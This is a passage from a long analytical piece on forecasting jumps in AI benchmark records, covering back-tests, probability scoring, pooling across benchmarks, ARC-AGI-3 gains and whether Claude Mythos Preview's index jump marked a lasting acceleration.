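|---|---|
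| No change | 1.87 |
| Same as the last step | 1.59 |
| Average pace so far × days since the last record | 1.20 |
| Average of all earlier steps | 0.90 |

Predicting no change is a weak baseline here because a new record must be higher than the old one. It is a stronger baseline when forecasting for a fixed date, since the record may not have changed by then. Predicting a repeat of the last gain did badly, as expected if successive gains are only weakly related. The trend forecast did worse than the plain average, even with the advantage of using each actual release date. Eight forecasts are too few to conclude that waiting time is irrelevant, but they give no reason to prefer the more complicated trend method.

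This back-test makes the forecasts look better than they would have in real use, because all the scores come from the September 2026 edition. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, based on an earlier edition, gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, compared with 153.06 in the later table. GPT-5 is set at 150 on the published scale, so Gemini 3 Pro's apparent lead over GPT-5 shrank by almost a quarter. A strict back-test would use the edition that existed on each forecast date, which is possible only if the old files were saved.

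The forecaster must fix the starting point and the method in advance, as with the threshold. Otherwise they could try 20 versions and keep the best, whose test score tends to overstate how well it will forecast new data because of the winner's curse.

### Scoring probabilities

A 10% forecast can't be judged right or wrong from one record, so the back-test needs a score for probabilities. Two scores are commonly used. In both, f is the forecast probability of a jump, and lower scores are better.

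Brier score = average of (f − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a jump and 0 otherwise

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a jump occurs, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% raises the Brier score by about a fifth, from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic score, from 2.3 to 4.6. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for rare jumps, where the forecaster needs to distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

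Back-testing the jump estimates on the same eight records gives an awkward result.

| Forecast | First and last probability | Jumps expected | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps never happen | 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal curve | 17%, 4% | 0.7 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Count with weak prior | 30%, 13% | 1.5 | 0.040 | 0.21 |

The only jump in the series, o1's, falls in the part used for fitting. None of the eight later records was a jump, so the lowest forecast scores best, and the absurd claim that jumps never happen gets a perfect score. A single jump would give that claim an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

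One more record could also reverse the order of the other two on the logarithmic score. If a ninth record had been a jump, with forecasts of 3.2% from the normal curve and 11.5% from the count, the count would have the better logarithmic score, 0.43 against 0.46. The normal curve would still have the better Brier score, 0.11 against 0.12.

A low Brier score can also look more impressive than it is when jumps are rare. If 5% of records are jumps, someone who always forecasts 5% scores 0.0475, where 0 is perfect, without distinguishing one record from another. A forecaster's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of a constant forecast.

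Calibration is a separate check. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of a jump, jumps follow about 10% of the time. Eight forecasts are too few to test this directly, but their probabilities can be added up and compared with the number of jumps, which was zero. The total is 1.5 expected jumps for the count with the prior and 0.7 for the normal curve. If those probabilities were right, there would be no jumps 18% of the time for the count with the prior and 50% of the time for the normal curve, so neither method fails the check.

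### Signs of a bad baseline

Some faults are visible before a forecaster has enough jumps to compare scores.

- Leaving out one record, or starting the series one record earlier, changes the probability several times over. The forecaster should leave out each record in turn and report the range.
- The baseline gives a probability of exactly zero to a jump, or one in millions, when the series has only a dozen changes.
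- It gives real probability to impossible results, such as a falling record or a score above the ceiling.
- Most new scores land outside its 90% intervals, or, over a long run of forecasts, none ever does. The second fault means that the intervals are too wide.
- The errors keep falling on the same side. Five in a row on one side would happen by luck about 6% of the time, and a longer run probably means that the pace has changed.
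- It does no better than the average of past changes, despite using more information.
- The answer depends on which edition of the scores the forecaster downloaded.

The ECI baseline has the first and last of these faults, and its normal-curve version has the second and third as well.

### How many jumps separate two baselines

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that a new record is a jump at 3% and another at 12%. A jump is four times as likely under the second baseline, so each one multiplies the odds favouring 12% over 3% by 4. Each ordinary record multiplies those odds by 0.88/0.97, or about 0.91, so about 14 ordinary records cancel one jump.

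Starting from even odds, a forecaster might want odds of 20 to 1 before dropping one of the two. If d is the average amount by which a record changes the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true baseline, then

records needed ≈ ln(20) / d

When the true chance is 12%, d = 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.03) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.97) = 0.081. The same formula gives the other rows.

| Rival baselines | True chance | Records needed | Jumps among them | Years at seven records a year |
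|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 12% | 12% | 37 | 4 to 5 | 5 |
| 3% and 12% | 3% | 57 | 2 | 8 |
| 5% and 10% | 10% | 145 | 14 to 15 | 21 |
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 179 | 9 | 26 |

These are averages, so some series would take longer. Detecting a change in the pace of progress takes much less data. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, because every new score gives some information about the slope. Estimates of how often large jumps occur depend mainly on the jumps themselves, and the ECI has had only a handful since 2023. No single AI benchmark is likely to last the 20 years needed to tell 5% from 10%, so a forecaster who needs that precision has to use jumps from other series.

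## Pooling many benchmarks to estimate rare jumps

Distinguishing a 5% chance of a jump from a 10% chance takes roughly 150 to 180 records. No single benchmark will supply that many, but twenty benchmarks with nine records each would. Pooling the records helps only if the benchmarks are similar enough for a jump on one to be evidence about the others.

### How benchmarks lend each other information

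Suppose that 5% of records across many benchmarks are jumps. If a forecaster estimated the jump rate separately for each benchmark, most estimates would be 0%, because a series of eight records has a 66% chance of containing no jump. If the forecaster instead used 5% for every benchmark, the estimates would not reflect any real differences between benchmarks.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between these extremes. It assumes that each benchmark has its own rate of jumps and that these rates come from a shared distribution, which the forecaster estimates from all the data. Each benchmark's estimate then moves towards the shared average, and it moves further when the benchmark has fewer records. This is shrinkage, and Kelley's formula for test scores is a simple case of it. For jump rates the formula is

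estimated rate = (own jumps + w × shared rate) / (own records + w)

where w is the weight of the shared rate, measured in records. It depends on how much the benchmarks truly differ. If m is the shared rate and V is the variance of the true rates between benchmarks, then

w = m(1 − m)/V − 1

If the shared rate is 5% and the benchmarks' true rates have an SD of 6.6 percentage points, the shared rate gets a weight of about 10 records, and the estimate for the ECI is 6.8%, as before. If the benchmarks are more alike, with an SD of 2.2 points, the weight is about 100 records and the estimate is 5.4%. The forecaster needs many benchmarks to choose between these weights, because a single series contains no information about V.

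### A model of 435 benchmarks

The closest precedent for such a baseline is *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, by Erdil and Sevilla of Epoch AI (2023). They modelled the size of every new record, which uses more of the data than counting jumps does. They collected results up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that listed published machine-learning results, and kept the benchmarks that report a percentage, such as accuracy or error rate. This gave them 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, an average of fewer than four per benchmark. The longest series had 13.

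They converted all scores to log-odds, so that gains on different benchmarks had a common unit, and fitted

ln(gain) = α + β × ln(t) + ε

Here t is the number of records so far, so t = 1 for the first improvement. Each benchmark has its own α, which sets the typical size of its gains. The parameter β sets how quickly gains shrink as records accumulate, and ε is the unpredictable part of each gain. The fit used 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements each.

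| Quantity | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | −1.545 | The median first gain is 0.21 log-odds, for example from 50% to 55% |
| β | −0.573 | Doubling the number of records makes the typical gain a third smaller |
| Variance of α | 0.203 | A benchmark 1 SD above average has gains 1.6 times as large |
| Variance of ε | 1.16 | A gain 1 SD above expectation is 2.9 times as large |

The equation describes the logarithm of the gain, so it avoids one of the faults of the normal curve fitted to the ECI, which could produce negative record improvements. It also allows for occasional gains many times the usual size.

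The two variances determine the shrinkage. After n gains, the weight on a benchmark's own history is

n × 0.203 / (n × 0.203 + 1.16)

which is 15% after one gain, 34% after three and 68% after twelve. If a benchmark's first three gains were each three times the usual size, the pooled forecast for its next gain would be only about 1.5 times the usual size. Single gains vary so much that three large ones are weak evidence of a fast benchmark.

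Erdil and Sevilla used the same β for every benchmark because letting it vary did not improve the predictions. If β were below −1, the gains would shrink so fast that the record could never pass a certain level. At −0.573, the gains add up without limit, so the researchers saw no sign that benchmarks in general were close to a ceiling. They still suspected that most benchmarks have a lowest achievable error rate above zero, and that progress might slow as systems approached it.

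### What video-game records added

A series of three or four records is too short to show how gains shrink. Erdil and Sevilla found longer series in speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They used 1,731 world records from 25 categories, each with at least 50 records, and found that the typical improvement followed a power law, shrinking as the number of earlier records grew. They then applied a power law of the same form to AI benchmarks.

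The speedrun data also show when pooling is worthwhile. The researchers fitted the pooled model to the first few records in each category and used it to predict all later improvements. They fitted each separate model to only one category, but used every record before the one being predicted.

| Records before the first forecast | Error if predicting no improvement | Error with separate fits | Error with the pooled model |
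|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55% | 3.54% | 3.29% |
| 10 | 3.33% | 3.22% | 3.20% |
| 30 | 1.36% | 1.25% | 1.27% |

When forecasts began after three records, fitting each category separately was hardly better than predicting no improvement, and the pooled model clearly beat both. The separate fits were slightly ahead of the pooled model when forecasts began after 30 records. Most AI benchmarks have few records, so they are closer to the three-record case in this table.

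Erdil and Sevilla also considered a simpler explanation of records, in which every attempt is a random draw from one fixed distribution and attempts come at a constant rate. A record in the top 10% of the distribution takes about ten attempts to beat. The new record will on average be in the top 5%, so the next takes about twenty. The gaps between records should therefore grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. In both the speedrunning and the AI data, the gaps stayed roughly constant or grew slowly, so Erdil and Sevilla rejected this explanation.

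The ECI records conflict with the theory just as clearly. The first gap between records was 96 days. If each gap had been 2.7 times as long as the one before, the twelfth would have been about 16,000 years, but it was 47 days. The theory could still fit these records if sampling kept getting faster, but Erdil and Sevilla object that a freely chosen sampling rate can fit any series of records and so explains very little.

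### How well the model predicted

The researchers tested the model by hiding the last improvement on each of the 254 benchmarks, fitting the model to the other 967 improvements and predicting the hidden ones. Their main measure, the mean L² error, gives extra weight to large misses.

| Forecast | Mean L² error | Mean L¹ error (all misses weighted by size) |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 24.0% | 16.9% |
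| Pooled model, exponential decline in gains | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Pooled model, power-law decline in gains | 16.9% | 10.6% |

The power-law model's L² error was 30% lower than that of a "no improvement" forecast, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But that baseline is easy to beat here, as it was in the ECI back-test. The series were too short for Erdil and Sevilla to build a good forecast from each benchmark's recent average. They could build one for speedruns, and the pooled model's advantage over it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), although the pooled model used much less data. The result supports pooling over ignoring past gains, but it doesn't show that the power law itself is right, because the exponential version was nearly as accurate.

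### Where "once in 50" comes from

Erdil and Sevilla conclude that roughly one in 50 improvements should be about ten times the recent size. They derive this from the SD of ε, which is close to 1. On a bell curve, 2.3% of values are more than 2 SDs above the mean. Since ε is on a logarithmic scale, 2 SDs multiply the gain by e², or 7.4, which they round up to ten. They also checked the model's actual errors, and about 2% were off by a factor of 7.4.

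For a gain of exactly ten times the expected size, the probability is slightly lower:

P(gain ≥ 10 × median) = 1 − Φ(ln(10) / 1.08) = 1.6%

This is about one in 60. The estimate for a new benchmark must also include the variance of α, because the benchmark's own pace is still unknown. This raises the probability to 2.4%, or one in 41. The rule of one in 50 is a fair summary of both.

"Recent size" must mean the size the trend predicts, not the size of the last gain. The last gain is also partly luck, so comparing two single gains increases the SD from 1.08 to 1.08 × √2 = 1.52. An ordinary gain that follows a tiny one will often look like a tenfold leap. The chance that a gain is at least ten times the one before is 6.5%.

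A tenfold gain can also be small in absolute terms. On a benchmark whose records usually rise by 0.2 points, it is a gain of 2 points. On the ECI, where the average step is 2.15 points, it would be more than 21 points, and no step that large has ever occurred. The baselines of about 10% for a 5-point ECI step and 2% for a tenfold gain are therefore for different kinds of events.

### From one record to a year, and to the whole field

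If each record has a 2% chance of being a jump, a benchmark with ten records in a year has a chance of

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

of at least one. A forecaster who follows 30 such benchmarks will see 300 records, and the chance of at least one jump among them is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. The expected number is six. News that some benchmark somewhere has jumped is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual is happening, since a year without such news would be the surprise.

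The calculation treats records as independent, which they are not. One new model can set records on ten benchmarks on the same day, and whatever makes it good at one may make it good at the others. In the extreme case, the 300 records come from 30 models, and each model jumps either on all ten of its benchmarks or on none. The expected number of jumps is still six, but the chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. Actual records fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, so jumps should come in clusters, with quiet periods between them.

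A forecaster who scans the whole field needs a higher threshold for calling a jump surprising. Under Erdil and Sevilla's model, the largest of 300 independent gains would typically be about 21 times the size expected on its benchmark. To be surprising at the usual 5% level, it would have to be about 47 times the expected size.

### Testing the old model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent case with several large gains in a row. Its small puzzle games come without instructions, so a system has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game. The official scores come from 55 private games. A system's score on each level is the square of its efficiency. If a typical successful player needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%.

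The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Opus 4.7 (0.18%). Opus 4.8 set the next record, 1.5%, which ARC Prize announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra in ARC Prize's Standard harness.

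The table compares each gain with the medians that Erdil and Sevilla's model predicts for the first four improvements on a new benchmark.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Score | Gain in log-odds | Predicted median | Ratio | Chance of a gain this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 June | 1.5% | 1.11 | 0.21 | 5 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | before 24 July | 7.8% | 1.71 | 0.14 | 12 | 1.7% |
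| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | 1.63 | 0.11 | 14 | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 1.36 | 0.10 | 14 | 1.2% |

Astra's gain is the largest in points, at 32.5, but in log-odds it is smaller than the two before it. The probabilities do not account for the benchmark's own history. If the forecaster updates the estimate of α after each record, as they should in a hierarchical model, the last three probabilities rise to 2.6%, 3.2% and 5.0%. The updates raise the model's estimate of how fast scores improve on ARC-AGI-3, but shrinkage toward the average across benchmarks limits the increase.

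The four gains can also be tested together using their geometric mean, which is 11 times the predicted size. The average of four logarithmic gains has a variance of 0.203 + 1.16/4 = 0.49, so the probability of a result this extreme on a benchmark picked at random is about 1 in 2,600.

### How much of the result is measurement

The early scores are so close to zero that small changes in method can cause large changes in log-odds. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, half the figure in the foundation's April paper. That revision raised the score by 0.70 log-odds, more than three times the predicted median for a first gain. In June, ARC Prize also changed the instructions it gives to every model and did not retest the six earlier models, because of the cost.

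A forecaster who counted only gains between 5% and 95% would keep the steps to Opus 5 and to Astra. Together these have a probability of about 1 in 740, so the floor does not explain the whole result.

Squaring the efficiency also enlarges the gains. Near zero, a system that becomes twice as efficient gets four times the score. Taking the square root of each score roughly reverses this and reduces the four gains to 0.61, 1.02, 1.15 and 1.14 log-odds. They are still 3 to 12 times the predicted medians, with a joint probability of 1 in 360. The square root probably overcorrects, because low scores also reflect levels that a system never finished, and squaring has no effect on those.

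A missing test may also have changed the sequence. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites ARC Prize as the source of a score of about 20% for models of that class. If a verified 20% had directly followed Opus 4.8's 1.5%, the series would have contained a gain of 2.8 log-odds, larger than any in the table, and Sol's 7.8% would not have been a record.

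### Two harnesses, two records

Astra has a second score from the same day, 99.9%, in what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes.

Astra's two scores differ by 6.4 log-odds, which is more than the main series' total progress of 5.8 from March to September. Comparing Opus 5's 30.16% with Astra's 99.9% would give a gain 80 times the predicted median, with a probability of about 1 in 12,000. The like-for-like gain has a probability of about 1 in 85.

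OpenAI had already measured the effect of similar settings on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The settings alone added 1.40 log-odds, slightly more than the difference between Opus 5 and Astra. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings of this kind if testers report them along with the cost.

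### The same test on steadier records

Results on ARC-AGI-3 alone cannot show whether the 2021 model is out of date or the benchmark is exceptional. The ECI rose steadily in the first half of 2026 and can serve as a comparison once its increases are converted to log-odds. One ECI point corresponds to about 0.08 log-odds on a benchmark with a gradual curve, such as WeirdML, and about 0.20 on the original ARC-AGI, which has a steep curve. The table treats the four ECI records of 2026 as if they were the first four improvements on a new benchmark of each kind.

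| Record | Gain in ECI points | Gain, gradual curve | Chance of a gain this large | Gain, steep curve | Chance of a gain this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.15 | 0.09 | 76% | 0.24 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.33 | 0.19 | 41% | 0.48 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.16 | 0.26 | 24% | 0.65 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 65% | 0.16 | 34% |

None of these gains is surprising. SWE-bench Verified, a real benchmark with many small records, also fits the model. Its record rose 13 times in 2025 by a median of 0.8 points, or about 0.04 log-odds from a score of 75%. The model's median is 0.07 log-odds for a seventh gain and 0.045 for a fifteenth.

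The model's spread also fits the 12 ECI steps from o1 to Claude Fable 5, whose logarithms have an SD of 0.87, compared with 1.08 for the old benchmarks. Its predicted decline in step size does not fit as well. With β at −0.573, the last six steps should have averaged about half the size of the first six, but they were only 11% smaller. With 12 steps, this difference could be chance. It could also last, because the model dates from a time when researchers often built a system for one benchmark and then ran out of easy improvements to it. General-purpose models now set many of the records, and each new generation brings improvements that its developers did not make for any particular test.

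General capability explains little of the largest ARC-AGI-3 gain in 2026 before Astra's. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are half an ECI point apart, but their official ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 22 points. Something specific to the benchmark or its harness must have contributed.

### Choosing the benchmark after the jump

ARC-AGI-3 is in this comparison because it jumped. The probability of 1 in 2,600 would be right if a forecaster had picked the benchmark in March, before any of the gains. For someone who looks over the whole field and picks the most dramatic series, the relevant number is the chance that any benchmark would do the same. With 435 independent benchmarks, as in Erdil and Sevilla's data, it is

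1 − (1 − 1/2,600)⁴³⁵ = 15%

With the square-rooted scores, the forecaster should expect about one such series among 435. The sequence is remarkable for ARC-AGI-3 alone, but a group of 435 series could include a similar one even if the rate of benchmark jumps hasn't changed.

This correction assumes that ARC-AGI-3 belongs with the other 435, which is doubtful. Its designers deliberately chose tasks that people find easy and current AI systems cannot do, so scores were bound to start near zero. Scores on benchmarks of this kind may rise from very low to very high faster than on most. The first ARC-AGI is another example. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that scores took four years to rise from 0% to 5% before OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%. O3's score is a gain of 4.1 log-odds over GPT-4o's 5%. But *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a 2024 competition entry had reached 53.5% on a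 private version of the test. O3's gain over that entry is 1.0 log-odds, although the two sets of tasks differ. A separate baseline for benchmarks built to defeat current systems would be better, but it would have to include those on which progress stayed slow.

Erdil and Sevilla's sample has the opposite selection problem, because they needed at least three improvements per benchmark to fit the model. A benchmark that went from 20% to 95% in one step would have had little room for two more improvements, so it would often have been left out. The true frequency of very large gains may therefore be higher than one in 50.

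### Adding the date

The model predicts the size of the next record but not when it will come. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla added a second model for the time between records. Their combined forecast of each record eight weeks ahead had an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no change. They did not model timing for AI benchmarks, so in March 2026 a forecaster would have had to guess how many ARC-AGI-3 records to expect. There were four in 162 days, or about nine a year. With nine records a year and a 2% chance that each is a tenfold gain, the chance of at least one such gain within a year is 17%.

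The pooled model can also forecast the next record after Astra's in the Standard harness. The predicted median for a fifth gain on an average benchmark is 0.085 log-odds, which would raise ARC-AGI-3's score from 62.7% to 65%. Based on ARC-AGI-3's history alone, the gain would be 11 times as large and the score would reach 80%. After four gains, that history has a weight of 41%, so the pooled forecast is 2.6 times the gain on an average benchmark, or a score of 68%. The 95% interval runs from 63% to 93%.

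## Judging whether a reported jump will last

A score far above trend has three possible explanations. It may be an outlier, raised by noise or by an advantage that will not recur. It may be a level shift, a lasting one-time rise after which scores grow at the old pace. Or the pace itself may have increased, so that later scores rise further above the old trend.

Nobody can tell on release day whether a jump will last, because lasting and temporary jumps differ only in how the next comparable models score. Suppose the trend rises by 13.6 points a year, a new model scores 5.8 points above it, and comparable models follow every three months.

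| Explanation | Residual now | Next release | Release after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Pace doubles | 5.8 | 9.2 | 12.6 |

If scores scatter around these values with an SD of 2 points, one release is enough to separate an outlier from a level shift. A next score exactly on the old line would be 67 times as probable after an outlier as after a level shift. Separating a level shift from a doubled pace takes longer. A next score 5.8 points above the line would be only 4 times as probable under a level shift as under a doubled pace, but a second such score would multiply that ratio by 320. Smaller jumps are much harder to judge. With a residual of 2 points, two releases exactly on the old line would be less than 3 times as probable after an outlier as after a level shift.

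### How much of a residual to keep

Before the next release, a forecaster can shrink the residual as Kelley's formula shrinks a test score:

expected lasting part = share that lasts × residual

The share of a residual that lasts is the fraction of the variance in past residuals that came from lasting differences. For the 5.8-point residual, this share has a large effect on the forecast.

| Share that lasts | Expected lasting lead in points | Lead in months | Expected gain over the next six months |
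|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 5.8 | 5.1 | 6.8 |

The last column starts with six months of ordinary progress, 6.8 points, and subtracts the part of the residual that fades.

The forecaster can estimate the share by correlating each past residual with the next one. In the 11 ECI records from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro, this correlation is −0.31, and the residual changed sign in nine of the ten consecutive pairs. Fitting the line to the same records pushes the correlation below zero, and with ten pairs the margin of error is about 0.6. Still, these data give no reason to think that a record far above the line raises the next one.

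Anthropic's Claude Opus models show the opposite pattern. Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 scored 4.0, 5.3, 3.9 and 1.6 points below the same line, so a forecaster who expected the next Opus model to land on it would have been too optimistic every time. The share that lasts can therefore be near zero for a series of records from competing companies and high for one model family's distance from the line. A new kind of model has no such history, so the forecaster has to use a range of shares.

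### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, because the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In the system card, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic compared the model with earlier Claude models on its own version of the ECI. That version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

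Earlier Claude models' scores on the index had followed a nearly straight line. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted the line to eight models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead. Its score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and called them "quite large".

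Anthropic also estimated how much the pace had increased by splitting the series at an earlier model, fitting a line to each part and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the split at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.28) with the split at Opus 4.6.

The estimates differ so much because both later lines end on the unusual score. Opus 4.6 came out 61 days, or a sixth of a year, before Mythos Preview, so each point of residual adds six points a year to the slope of a line between the two. A residual of 5.8 points adds 35 points a year to a trend of 13.6, which makes the pace look 3.6 times as fast. A residual of 2.3 points would make it look twice as fast.

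Starting the new trend line at Opus 4.5 spreads the same residual over 134 days and adds another model near the old trend. If both Opus models were exactly on the old trend, the best line from Opus 4.5 onwards would be only 1.9 times as steep as the old one. A real acceleration that began with Opus 4.5 would produce similar slopes from either starting point. If the slope depends on a single high score, it gets steeper the later the line starts, even if the score reflects a level shift with no change in pace.

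The estimated speed-up also depends on which release date is used. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026, objects that such comparisons date other models from general availability but Mythos Preview from its announcement, and notes that the model was still not generally available four weeks later. Dating it 30 days later would reduce the speed-up in the simplified calculation from 3.6-fold to 2.4-fold.

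Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index at each past release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. The upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly with the data and method. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

### Why Opus 4.7 did not settle the question

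Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored about 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual margin of error. This may not be regression to the mean, because Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller class of model than Mythos Preview and was not a second attempt at the same kind. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded Opus 4.7 fell short of Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd infers from Mythos Preview's price, about five times higher, that the model is about five times larger.

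The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that a larger model should be above a trend set by smaller ones. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he treats the new result as a measure of what the extra size added. The two residuals differ by 4.8 points on Anthropic's index. The public ECI shows a similar gap two months later, when Claude Fable 5, a model of the larger class, scored 4.75 points higher than Opus 4.8. Ordinary progress over the 12 days between them explains only 0.4 points of that difference.

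Opus 4.7 is therefore evidence against a speed-up across all of Anthropic's models, but it cannot show whether the next large model would keep the lead. It also came too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was helping Anthropic develop better models, which would be one cause of a lasting change of pace.

Todd considers four explanations for the jump: a fluke or catching up with competitors, an unusually large increase in training computation, general skills that let a model handle ever longer tasks, and AI speeding up research. He finds the first two most plausible. A one-time increase in computation would raise performance without changing the later pace of progress, while the last two explanations would change that pace.

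Anthropic's evidence also counts against the idea that AI caused the jump by speeding up research. Staff told the company that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI, although Anthropic kept the details secret. In a survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive (geometric mean). Anthropic calculated that even this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Mythos Preview could not have sped up the research behind its own jump, since only earlier models were available while Anthropic was building it.

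### Ahead of Claude or ahead of the field

Epoch AI's public table has no score for Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* estimates its score from benchmarks in Anthropic's system card and compares it with models from all companies.

| Measure | Compared with | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Earlier Claude models | 5 |
| Public ECI, from benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | All companies | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
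| Public ECI, with some benchmarks replaced or added | All companies | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | All companies | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro | All companies | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, without web search | All companies | 1.2 |

The ten-month lead on SWE-bench Verified is the least reliable. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, but OpenAI had found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. The model must have passed more than half of those faulty tasks. *How good is Mythos?* takes this as a sign that the model had memorised some solutions. Anthropic says memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement.

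The two versions of the index agree more closely than they appear to in the table. The public estimates for Mythos Preview, 160.4 and 161.5, are 1.6 and 2.7 points above the line through the 11 records up to March. The four previous Opus models were on average 3.7 points below that line. Relative to the line, Mythos Preview was 5.3 to 6.4 points better than their average, which is close to the 5.8 on Anthropic's index. Much of the jump was Claude catching up with the field. Opus 4.6 had already closed part of the gap, so the improvement over that model alone is smaller, at 3.1 to 4.3 points.

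According to Mowshowitz, the writer Ramez Naam argued that the jump was therefore not an acceleration for the field as a whole, but the researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Naam's conversion between the indices meant much. Mowshowitz prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, because it should have the same relative weaknesses on the index as they do. That comparison is right for forecasting the next Claude model, but the field is a better baseline for forecasting the overall record. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 only 16 days after the announcement, so the ECI record would have been about as high by the end of April even without Mythos Preview.

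### The releases that followed

Claude Fable 5 came out in June and Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5 is a much better comparison than Opus 4.7 because it is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's joint system card for the two. The forecasts below start from a score of 161 for Mythos Preview, near the middle of the public estimates, and use the pre-April trend of 13.4 points a year.

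| Explanation of the jump | Forecast for Fable 5, 9 June | Forecast for Fable 5.1, 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier, return to the old line | 161.1 | 164.2 |
| Level shift | 163.3 | 166.4 |
| Pace 1.86 times as fast | 165.3 | 171.1 |
| Pace 4.28 times as fast | 170.9 | 184.2 |
| Actual score | 162.5 | 164 |

Fable 5 landed between the forecasts for an outlier and a level shift, and Fable 5.1 landed almost on the old trend line. With a scatter of 2 points, the two scores are several hundred times as probable under a level shift as under the slower of the two accelerations, but less than twice as probable under an outlier as under a level shift. Fable 5.1's score comes from a later edition of the index, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about a point. Subtracting a point from Fable 5.1's score to correct for this increases the ratio for an outlier over a level shift to about 3 to 1,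 which is still weak evidence. On the public index, the original lead over the field was too small for two releases to show whether any of it lasted.

The smaller Opus class also caught up with Mythos Preview, in about three and a half months. At 13.6 points a year, closing the 4.8-point gap between the classes would have taken just over four months. In May, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Opus 5 followed on 24 July with a public score of 161.6, about the same as the estimates for Mythos Preview. That score was 1.2 points below the pre-April line, closer to it than any earlier Opus model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as not more capable overall than Fable 5. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's own index also rates its performance as similar to that of the Mythos models.

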